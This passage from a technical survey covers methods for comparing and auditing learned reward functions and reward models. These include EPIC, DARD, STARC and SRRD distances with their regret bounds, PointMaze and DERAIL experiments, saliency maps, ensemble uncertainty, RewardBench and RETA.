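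Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from some fixed distribution, and $A$ is an action drawn from another. The formula takes the reward of a step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it starts. The remaining term is the same for every step and only centres the result.

To see why shaping disappears, suppose we shape $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ whose average over the state distribution is $\bar\Phi$. The table shows what the shaping adds to each term.

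| Term | Added by shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-R(s,A,S')$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| $-\gamma R(S,A,S')$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form, whichever distributions we choose.

The formula evaluates the reward on arbitrary pairs of states without using the environment's transition probabilities, so it includes steps that the training environment never produces. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a step that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is later used.

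### Correlation and coverage

EPIC then draws transitions from a *coverage distribution* and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones.

In the three-room example, the reward depends only on the room the agent enters, so the canonical form just subtracts the average. If the rooms have equal weight, the intended reward becomes (1, 0, −1) and the rival becomes (1, −1, 0). Their covariance is 1/3 and each has a variance of 2/3, so the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is $\sqrt{0.5/2} = 0.5$. The table compares several other rewards with the intended one.

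| Reward | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) or (20, 10, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1), the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any uncorrelated reward | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

The rewards in the second and third rows are the same distance from the intended reward but cause different mistakes. With all rooms open, the rival does no harm, while (1, 2, 0) sends the agent to B and loses 1. With A closed, the rival does harm and (1, 2, 0) does not. EPIC summarises disagreement over all the transitions it covers, so it can't show which environments will expose the disagreement.

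The distance also depends on the weights in the coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out room C, only A and B remain. Both rewards are higher for A than for B, so their correlation is 1 and the distance between the intended reward and its rival is zero.

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a 3 by 3 gridworld. The rewards have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. If the agent can slip, one reward makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay well away from a "cliff" with a reward of −4, and the other does not. The rewards would seem equivalent in a rollout on the non-slippery grid, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

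EPIC also did better than two simpler distances. One of them correlates the total returns of whole episodes, which the T-REX paper had compared in scatter plots. It is unreliable when episodes start in different states, because shaping changes each return by the potential of its starting state. With suitable potentials, any two rewards can appear almost identical or almost opposite. The other distance searches by gradient descent for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. For rewards that differ only by shaping, in a task where a point moves along a line, the return correlation gave a distance of 0.56, the gradient descent search gave 0.58, and EPIC gave less than 0.001.

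### The regret bound

Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\hat R$ the learned one and $\hat\pi$ a policy that is optimal for $\hat R$. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Regret}_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The factors are as follows:

- $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the intended reward, the square root of its average square over the coverage distribution. The distance ignores scale, so the bound has to put it back.
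- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, or roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.
- $K$ measures how far the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that matter. At any time, an optimal policy for either reward must be at most $K$ times as likely to produce a given transition as the coverage distribution is.

The 16 is the product of three factors in the proof, $2 \times 2 \times 4$. If we scale both canonical rewards to a typical size of 1, their average absolute difference is at most $2D_{\text{EPIC}}$. Any policy's return under one scaled reward then differs from its return under the other by at most $K/(1-\gamma)$ times that average. The regret compares two policies, the best one for $R$ and the best one for $\hat R$, so this gap counts twice. The canonical form is a sum of four terms, each no larger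 than the original reward in typical size, so returning to the original scale multiplies the bound by 4.

The bound is very loose. For the rival in the three-room example, $K$ is 3, because a policy can enter one room every time while the coverage distribution gives each room a third of the weight. The typical reward is $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$, and there is only one step. The bound is then $16 \times 3 \times 1.29 \times 0.5 \approx 31$, but the largest possible regret is 2. To guarantee that the agent picks the right room, the bound would have to be below 1, which requires a distance under about 0.016.

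Unlike rollout evaluation, the bound also applies to environments nobody has tested. It holds for any transition probabilities and starting states, as long as $K$ allows for the steps that occur there. A uniform coverage distribution is always enough, but $K$ can then be as large as the number of possible triples of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 in a 10 by 10 grid with four moves. Leaving steps that will never happen out of the distribution makes $K$ smaller and the bound tighter. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous environments, assuming that the rewards change smoothly. In both cases, the regret approaches zero as the distance does.

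EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality. If a benchmark's designers fit a stand-in reward within 0.05 of the true one, a learned reward at distance 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The designers therefore need to evaluate the true reward, which takes a lot of resources, only once.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well policies do in PointMaze, the small maze Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. The agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave's team learned rewards in four ways: regression on the true reward of each step, comparisons of short fragments, AIRL with a reward that depends only on the state, and AIRL with a reward that depends on the state and action. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the data.

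For each learned reward, they measured the EPIC distance to the true reward under three coverage distributions. One came from random play, one from an expert, and one from a mixture that switched between the two at random moments. They also trained nine new policies on each reward in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. The table gives these policies' average returns under the true reward; higher is better.

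| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Policy trained alongside | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
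| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained with the state-only reward scored −5.43, which would have made that reward look acceptable, but new policies trained on the same finished reward averaged −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable on the steps the original policy took but not on those an untrained policy takes. McKinney and colleagues later found much the same with rewards learned from comparisons. The EPIC distances of 0.4 and above indicated the problem without any policy training.

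The distance clearly separates the learned rewards into two groups, but it is much less informative within each group. The reward from comparisons is about twice as far from the truth as the regression reward, but its policies did better in the altered maze. Under the mixture, the state-and-action reward is more than twice as far from the truth as the state-only reward, but policies trained on either did badly. Rewards saved partway through training give stronger evidence of a finer relationship between distance and regret, because the two rose and fell together.

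The experiment does not compare the learning methods fairly, because regression and comparisons used fresh labelled data from the same distributions that the researchers used to measure the distance, while AIRL saw only expert demonstrations. The state-only result also conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding that state-only rewards did transfer to a maze with a moved wall. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation with mostly default settings. Their AIRL results varied a lot between runs, and they kept the best of five.

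EPIC was fairly stable across the three ordinary coverage distributions. Each learned reward's distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the four rewards stayed the same. EPIC was less reliable under more unusual distributions. When the researchers confined random play to a tiny square away from the goal, the nearly perfect regression reward had a distance of 0.71, about what an unrelated reward would get. The paper's text reports one change in ranking among four such distributions, but its table shows two.

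### Mirage, a reward built to fool the measure

The last row of the table is *Mirage*, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make their own method fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on *Mirage* goes to that state and scores about −30.

Random play rarely reaches the mirage, and the expert has no reason to go near it. On random or expert play alone, Mirage therefore appears closer to the true reward than any of the four rewards learned from data. The mixture exposes the flaw because the expert's moves take the agent around the wall and the random moves then carry it off the direct path.

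These results are consistent with the regret bound. The optimal policy for Mirage spends its time where random play almost never goes, so $K$ is enormous and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. In the three-room example, if the learned reward leads the agent to C and the coverage distribution gives C a weight of 1 percent, $K$ is already 100.

Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad over plausible transitions, and note that any test that treats the reward as a black box is informative only about the transitions it visits. This limit applies to rollout evaluation too, but rollout evaluation catches Mirage because training a policy is itself a search for places where the learned reward is high. Given the condition on $K$, one way to combine the two methods is to include steps from a policy trained on the learned reward in the coverage distribution. This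 removes much of the saving in computation but covers the errors most likely to matter. The mixture worked in PointMaze partly because the maze is small. In a large environment, random and expert play may both miss the flaw.

### Distances that use the environment

A drawback of EPIC's independence from the environment is that the averages in its canonical form include the learned reward's values on impossible steps. These values are usually arbitrary because the reward was never trained on such steps.

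Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD). It has almost the same canonical form,

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr],$$

but $S'$ is now a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The first two averages therefore use only steps that the environment can produce. The third can still include impossible ones, because $S''$ follows $s'$ and not necessarily $S'$. Shaping cancels as before. DARD requires a model of the environment, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it.

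*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC because its regret bound is relative to the size of the reward everywhere, including places the agent can't reach, whereas the people using the agent care about what it could have earned. Suppose there is a fourth room, D, which the agent can't currently enter. The intended reward for the four rooms is (2, 1, 0, 100) and the learned reward is (0, 1, 2, 100). With equal weights, the shared 100 dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only 0.016. But the learned reward sends the agent to C, where it gets none of the intended reward it could have earned. EPIC's bound still holds, because the typical size of the reward is now 50 and the bound comes to about 53.

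EPIC's result is not unreasonable, since if someone opens D, both rewards will send the agent there. It answers a question about many environments at once. *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that answer the question for one environment. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Put each reward into a canonical form that removes both shaping and $S'$-redistribution, the changes that cannot affect how policies rank in that environment.
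2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter. If the canonical form is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
3. Measure an ordinary distance between the two results.

One suitable canonical form is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr] - V_\pi(s),$$

where $\pi$ can be any fixed policy, such as random play. This is the advantage function of $\pi$. Computing it requires only samples of what happens in the environment and an estimate of the policy's value.

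A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to study wrong models of the human. The table shows one such distance between the intended reward and its rival, with different rooms open. This distance uses random play for $\pi$ and the Euclidean distance, halved so that the maximum is 1.

| Open rooms | STARC distance | Regret of the rival's best policy |
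|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

EPIC gives a distance of 0.5 in every row unless someone changes the coverage distribution. STARC distinguishes the harmless cases from the harmful one, but only if the person using it knows which rooms will be open.

### Bounds from above and below

The first row of that table shows a positive distance with no regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound regret from below as well as above, but they define regret differently. Their *worst-case regret* is the largest possible fall in intended return when switching from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible intended returns.

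With all three rooms open, a policy that enters A half the time and B half the time is worth 1 under the rival reward, the same as always entering C. Training on the rival reward could therefore move from the first policy to the second without lowering the learned return, while the intended return drops from 1.5 to 0, three quarters of its full range of 2. A fully trained policy would be safe here, but one whose training stops short of the optimum might not be.

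For any STARC distance $d$ in an environment with finitely many states and actions, there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that, whenever the intended reward gives some policies higher returns than others,

$$L\,d(R,\hat R) \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U\,d(R,\hat R).$$

A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance with the same two properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constants are close, so two such distances can still differ a good deal in practice.

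This seems to contradict Gleave and colleagues, who state that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. Their argument uses an environment where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. Suppose every door leads to a random room and the reward depends only on the room. Every policy then earns 1 on average under the intended reward, so the regret is zero however wrong the learned reward is. This wouldn't hold if the agent were rewarded for opening a particular door, because some policies would then earn more than others. A distance chosen before the environment is known can't be zero for all pairs of rewards, so in some environment it will be too large to be a lower bound on regret.

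STARC avoids this by recomputing the distance for each environment. When every door leads to a random room, all actions have the same expected reward, so the canonical forms of any two such rewards are zero, and so is the STARC distance between them. Skalse and colleagues include this case in their definition of a lower bound. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, because they concern different quantities. EPIC's distance doesn't change with the environment but can bound regret only from above, while STARC's gives both upper and lower bounds but requires knowledge of the environment.

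Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described above. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of measures can have an even larger effect when the canonical form is kept the same. With EPIC's canonical form, one combination of size and distance measures based on the largest single difference reduced the correlation to 0.052.

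The results were less precise in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states. Skalse and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to four others, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward should have a distance of 0 but got 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target got 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. The order is right, but the estimate sums absolute values, so sampling noise always increases it. On this evidence, STARC can rank rewards in a continuous environment, but a single estimate of 0.9 would not show whether a reward is good.

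### When only a few transitions are available

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider the case where rewards are known only on recorded transitions. Their example is a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's averages also require rewards for the remaining pairs, which no recording will contain.

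If we average only over the recorded steps, shaping no longer cancels. The average reward for leaving a state $s$ includes $\gamma$ times the average potential of the states recorded after $s$. In EPIC's derivation that average is $\bar\Phi$ for every state, but here it differs between states, so part of the shaping stays in the canonical form and distorts the correlation. Nyanhongo and colleagues report that DARD is also sensitive to missing steps.

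Their distance, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), adds further averages to the canonical form so that it tolerates a wider range of recorded data. They tested it in settings including gridworlds, StarCraft II and hospital records, and report that it is more robust than the earlier distances when transitions are missing. In one test, they used IRL to infer rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then classified each reward by its nearest neighbours. SRRD placed rewards from the same agent closer together and those from different agents further apart. This helps to recognise agents, but it doesn't show that any of the inferred rewards was correct.

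They also object that STARC needs value functions. Estimating these takes repeated computation, which can be about as much as training a policy requires, and comparing rewards directly was mainly meant to avoid that computation. The objection is weaker for someone who can sample freely from a simulator, though the noisy Reacher estimates suggest that the sampling has to be extensive.

### Does the distance predict how well policies do?

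*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests EPIC on a larger scale, with discouraging results. The paper studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as program code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. Each benchmark task has a *reference reward* that the language model doesn't see. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between this reference and the best reward from each round of revision. They tested four systems, with ten runs of five rounds each, on ten robot-arm tasks and four other simulated robots.

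The EPIC distances to the reference reward averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and between 0.3 and 0.45 on the other tasks, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Revising the rewards mostly didn't bring them closer to the reference. Closer rewards didn't produce better policies either. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the rest, whereas both would be clearly negative if shorter distances went with better scores. On individual tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

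These figures don't refute the regret bound, because it limits the return lost under the reference reward, not the benchmark score. For the robot arm, the score is the fraction of episodes in which the arm succeeds at least once, while the reference reward also gives credit for partial progress such as reaching and grasping. The bound is also too loose to be useful at these distances. Even with perfect coverage, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a distance of 0.2 allow a loss of at least 320 times the typical reward for one step, which is more than three times the total from a hundred typical steps.

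The design of the test also made a strong correlation unlikely. The researchers compared only the best reward from each round, which leaves out most of the bad ones, and correlations shrink when the candidates are similar. They measured the distance on the play of a competent policy, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looks almost perfect. Each policy also had limited training, which favoured rewards that are easy to learn from. Shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from, and so can a larger spread of rewards over the policy's current behaviour. EPIC ignores shaping by design, so two rewards at distance zero can lead to very different scores after the same training.

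The result counts against using EPIC to choose among several reasonable rewards. Gleave and colleagues concluded that the distance predicts how well policy training succeeds, but their evidence from learned rewards came from one maze, where the good and bad rewards were far apart. Over 14 tasks with rewards of more similar quality, the distance had almost no predictive value. The two findings are consistent if EPIC can identify a reward that is badly wrong on the transitions covered but cannot rank the others.

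The reference reward may also differ from the intended one. In the same paper, two of the researchers watched policies on humanoid robot tasks and judged that all nine learned policies that had earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward were unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much on tasks that were supposed to require walking or crawling. A learned reward at distance zero from those reference rewards would encourage the same behaviour.

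## Testing and inspecting a reward when the intended one is unknown

EPIC and similar distances need a reference reward, but people usually learn a reward because they don't have one. The alternatives give weaker evidence. Researchers can test the algorithm on problems where the intended reward is known, inspect the reward it learned, estimate where that reward is unreliable, or check its rankings against people's choices.

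### Testing the algorithm on small problems

A low score on a complicated task could have many causes, so Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built tiny tasks that each isolate one skill or one known fault. They ran common algorithms 15 times on each task, using programs to supply the demonstrations and comparisons. The table lists some of the faults they found.

| Task | What it tests | What went wrong |
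|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Allowing for chance in the environment | The early form of maximum entropy IRL did badly, as theory predicts |
| EarlyTerm | Handling episodes that can end early | Some GAIL programs favoured long episodes and another favoured short ones |
| Parabola | Choosing from a continuous range of actions | One AIRL program came close to the expert, while another did worse than random |
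| Branching | Finding a reward that takes ten correct moves in a row | Learning from comparisons often missed the goal |
| InitShift | Starting somewhere the expert never went | Every method that used demonstrations failed |

In EarlyTerm, every step earns 1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. Two GAIL programs matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third did the opposite. Someone who tested only one program on one version could have concluded either that GAIL works or that it fails.

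In InitShift, an agent makes two left-or-right choices and ends in one of four places, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert goes right twice and earns 2. The learner starts after a left turn, so it can reach only the first two places, and the demonstrations give no information about which of them is better. Algorithms whose reward depended on the action did worse than random because they had learned to reward going right. Learning from comparisons solved the task easily because it could use comparisons between the learner's own trajectories.

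Freire and colleagues also looked at why learning from comparisons gave such variable results. The comparisons come from a policy that is training on the learned reward. When this policy first reaches a good state, the learned reward there is essentially random, and often lower than in familiar states. The policy then learns to avoid the state, so no later comparison can correct the error. They addressed this by making the policy act at random 10 percent of the time while collecting comparisons, which gave similar or substantially better returns on every task. A bonus for unusual behaviour helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with many states, probably because the agent explored too much.

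These tests can catch design flaws and programming errors quickly, but they can't show whether a particular reward learned from people is right. The researchers also left most settings at their defaults, so poor settings may have caused some of the failures.

To address the differences between programs, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) published *imitation*, a software package with seven algorithms, including AIRL, GAIL and the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. Automated tests cover 98 percent of the code. They also published reference scores on simulated robots with episodes of fixed length.

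In these tests, AIRL matched the expert on Half-Cheetah, scoring 3,444 against the expert's 3,465. On Ant it scored −110, compared with −356 for random play and 2,408 for the expert. Fu and colleagues had reported good results on a modified Ant, so the standard version may be unsuitable for AIRL. Behavioural cloning scored 1,953 on the standard version, so beating AIRL there is not much of an achievement. The reference scores help expose weak baselines like this one, but they measure only policies. A policy can score well even when the reward learned with it would fail to train a new policy.

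### Finding out what the reward depends on

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input most affect a network's output. To make one for a learned reward, researchers can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, or blur one region of the image at a time and record how much the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell used such maps to form hypotheses about learned rewards, then tested the hypotheses on images they made by hand.

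In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one of two corners of a grid. The reward network received one image from before each step and one from after. The correct method is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the reward depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network was checking only whether a goal was visible in that image, since the agent covers the goal when it gets there.

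The hand-made images confirmed this. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the grid contained no goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when the grid contained two goals and the agent had just reached one of them. The network had learned from correct reward values and matched them closely on ordinary steps, so testing it on more such steps would not have revealed the fault.

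The same method uncovered a shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. The score display in Breakout changes one step after the player earns a point, too late to help the network predict the reward.

A reward that relies on a wrong feature can still lead to good behaviour. In a grid with goals in both corners, the faulty reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. In Seaquest, removing the score display made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it earned 540 points, 58 percent of what a policy trained on the true reward earned without the display. With the display, the figure was 41 percent.

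Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important, whether or not it affects which policy is best. The maps therefore produce many false alarms, and they can also miss problems in situations that nobody examines. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that studies of trained agents still typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

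### Making the reward easier to read

Potential shaping can hide a simple goal behind complicated numbers. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for a potential $\Phi$ that makes the reward as readable as possible without changing which policies are optimal. One version minimises the average size of the rewards,

$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr|,$$

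which favours rewards that are zero on most steps. Another minimises the change in reward from one step to the next. A reward can be readable for different reasons, so they suggest showing the user the result of each version.

Suppose an algorithm learns rewards of 102, 100 and 101 for rooms A, B and C. A potential of 101 at the start changes these to 1, −1 and 0. A person can then easily see that C has a higher reward than B, and object if that is wrong.

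In a 10 by 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised a reward that was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. When they applied it to rewards learned from comparisons, the results were still noisy, and those for rewards learned by AIRL differed even more from the true reward. This suggests that the learned rewards contained real errors and were not just shaped versions of the true reward.

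The method depends on someone recognising a wrong reward by looking at it, which is easier in a grid than in a task with millions of possible steps. For mountain car, a task with continuous states, the researchers could only plot the reward along sample trajectories. Shaping also affects how easily a policy learns, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from what a reader would expect after seeing the readable version.

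A more recent approach is to learn a reward that people can read from the start. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search to find code that explains expert demonstrations. The paper reports accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and Android phone tasks. People can inspect and run the code, but they may still overlook what is missing from it. The reward for stacking Lego blocks was also readable, but its designers did not foresee that the arm would flip the block.

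### Estimating where the reward is uncertain

When the right answers are unknown, the usual guide to which of a reward's predictions to distrust is disagreement among an ensemble of reward networks. Christiano and colleagues used it to choose which comparisons to ask people about. If two networks both give answer A a 50 percent chance of being preferred to answer B, the choice may be that close. If one gives 10 percent and the other 90 percent, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the data do not determine the answer.

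Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested an ensemble of reward models on comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own random final layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time. Disagreement among the members was much less informative. When the researchers used it to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, the reward model was no more accurate than when they chose comparisons at random.

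To measure error directly, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers sampled from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles did somewhat better, but many confident predictions were still wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indirectly supports this. It finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The members of an ensemble built entirely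 on Llama would probably share Llama's biases and therefore agree on them.

Averaging reward models can still be worthwhile even when their disagreement is a poor indicator of error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, averaged three reward models of similar quality and found that the result stayed close to the best of the three, so averaging protects against accidentally choosing the worst one.

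### Accuracy and benchmark scores

The standard way to test a reward model for a language model is to measure its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning the fraction of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher reward. Low accuracy can reveal that the reward model has learned little or has memorised its training data. But the test answers usually come from language models other than the policy being trained, and Razin and colleagues warn that the result can therefore be a misleading guide to how well the reward model judges the policy's own answers.

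*RewardBench* (2024) turned this test into a public benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance by the policies trained on them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the correct answer from four, so guessing gives 25 percent instead of 50. About 70 percent of the prompts come from real conversations that had not been released before, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them. One part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring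 red to green. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predict performance in practice by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

The benchmark predicted the results of policy training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies that all started from the same language model. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, though both versions came from the same Llama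 base. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in policy training. The researchers therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

Two papers from 2026 also find that ordinary accuracy predicts policy quality poorly. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was between 0.22 and 0.38. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on one of them. Accuracy on that benchmark varied only from 73 to 76 percent, so it could hardly have separated the models. The team that proposed the new score reported the 0.95 correlation, and other groups would need to repeat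 the result.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture the preferences of individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and results after policy training was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. All three correlations are low. The values are also consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to establish that one benchmark is better.

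### Testing the highest-scoring answers

Accuracy gives equal weight to all pairs, but optimisation favours the answers with the highest rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how good those answers are. For each prompt $q$, let $r_q(a)$ be the reward of answer $a$ and $J_q(a)$ its quality according to a trusted judge. Their metric, RETA, takes the fraction $\eta$ of answers with the highest rewards and compares their quality with the average:

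$$\text{RETA}(\eta) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_q(a) \mid r_q(a) \text{ in the top } \eta\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_q(a)\bigr]}.$$

A value of 1 means performance no better than choosing at random. The test used 100 prompts with 256 answers each, and GPT-4 was the judge. Labelling the answers cost about $200, and anyone can now reuse the labels to test another reward model. The table compares the metric at $\eta = 1/4$ with accuracy on held-out human comparisons.

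| Reward model | Accuracy | RETA(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 1.184 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 |
| RMv1-7B | 75.0% | 1.057 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 |
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 1.032 |

RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement in quality, while Starling-7B achieved about a third. Chen and colleagues suspect that RAFT-3B was trained on the test data.

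Repeating the calculation with smaller values of $\eta$ shows whether quality keeps rising towards the very top of the ranking. For Deberta-0.3B and two other models, quality started to fall, an early sign of overoptimisation. The test covers only answers from one fixed language model, so it can miss errors that appear once a policy has moved further from that model. The researchers also left open whether RETA predicts the results of policy training.

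Using GPT-4 as the judge adds another source of error. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), several language models judged whether summaries were faithful to the original article. The models matched the human labels only 70 to 74 percent of the time. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, more often than the 73 percent agreement among the human raters. Agreement between two such judges is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

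Gehrmann also doubts that general benchmarks suit reward models. What counts as a good answer depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation that runs it. A hospital and a games company might reasonably want different rewards for the same answer, so a single leaderboard can't rank a reward model correctly for both.

### Auditing reward models directly

A benchmark can find only the faults that its designers thought to test for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) used a more open-ended search, scoring every possible one-token answer to questions about values. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model has a fixed list of them, so all of them can be scored. Across ten public reward models, the scores differed considerably, even between models with similar training objectives. The scores also changed with the wording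 of the question, favoured common tokens and showed biases against some identity groups.

The study of Llama and Gemma used the same kind of search. The main limit of this search is the length of the answers it can cover. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10 billion two-token answers, and a reward model may score a word differently inside a full reply.

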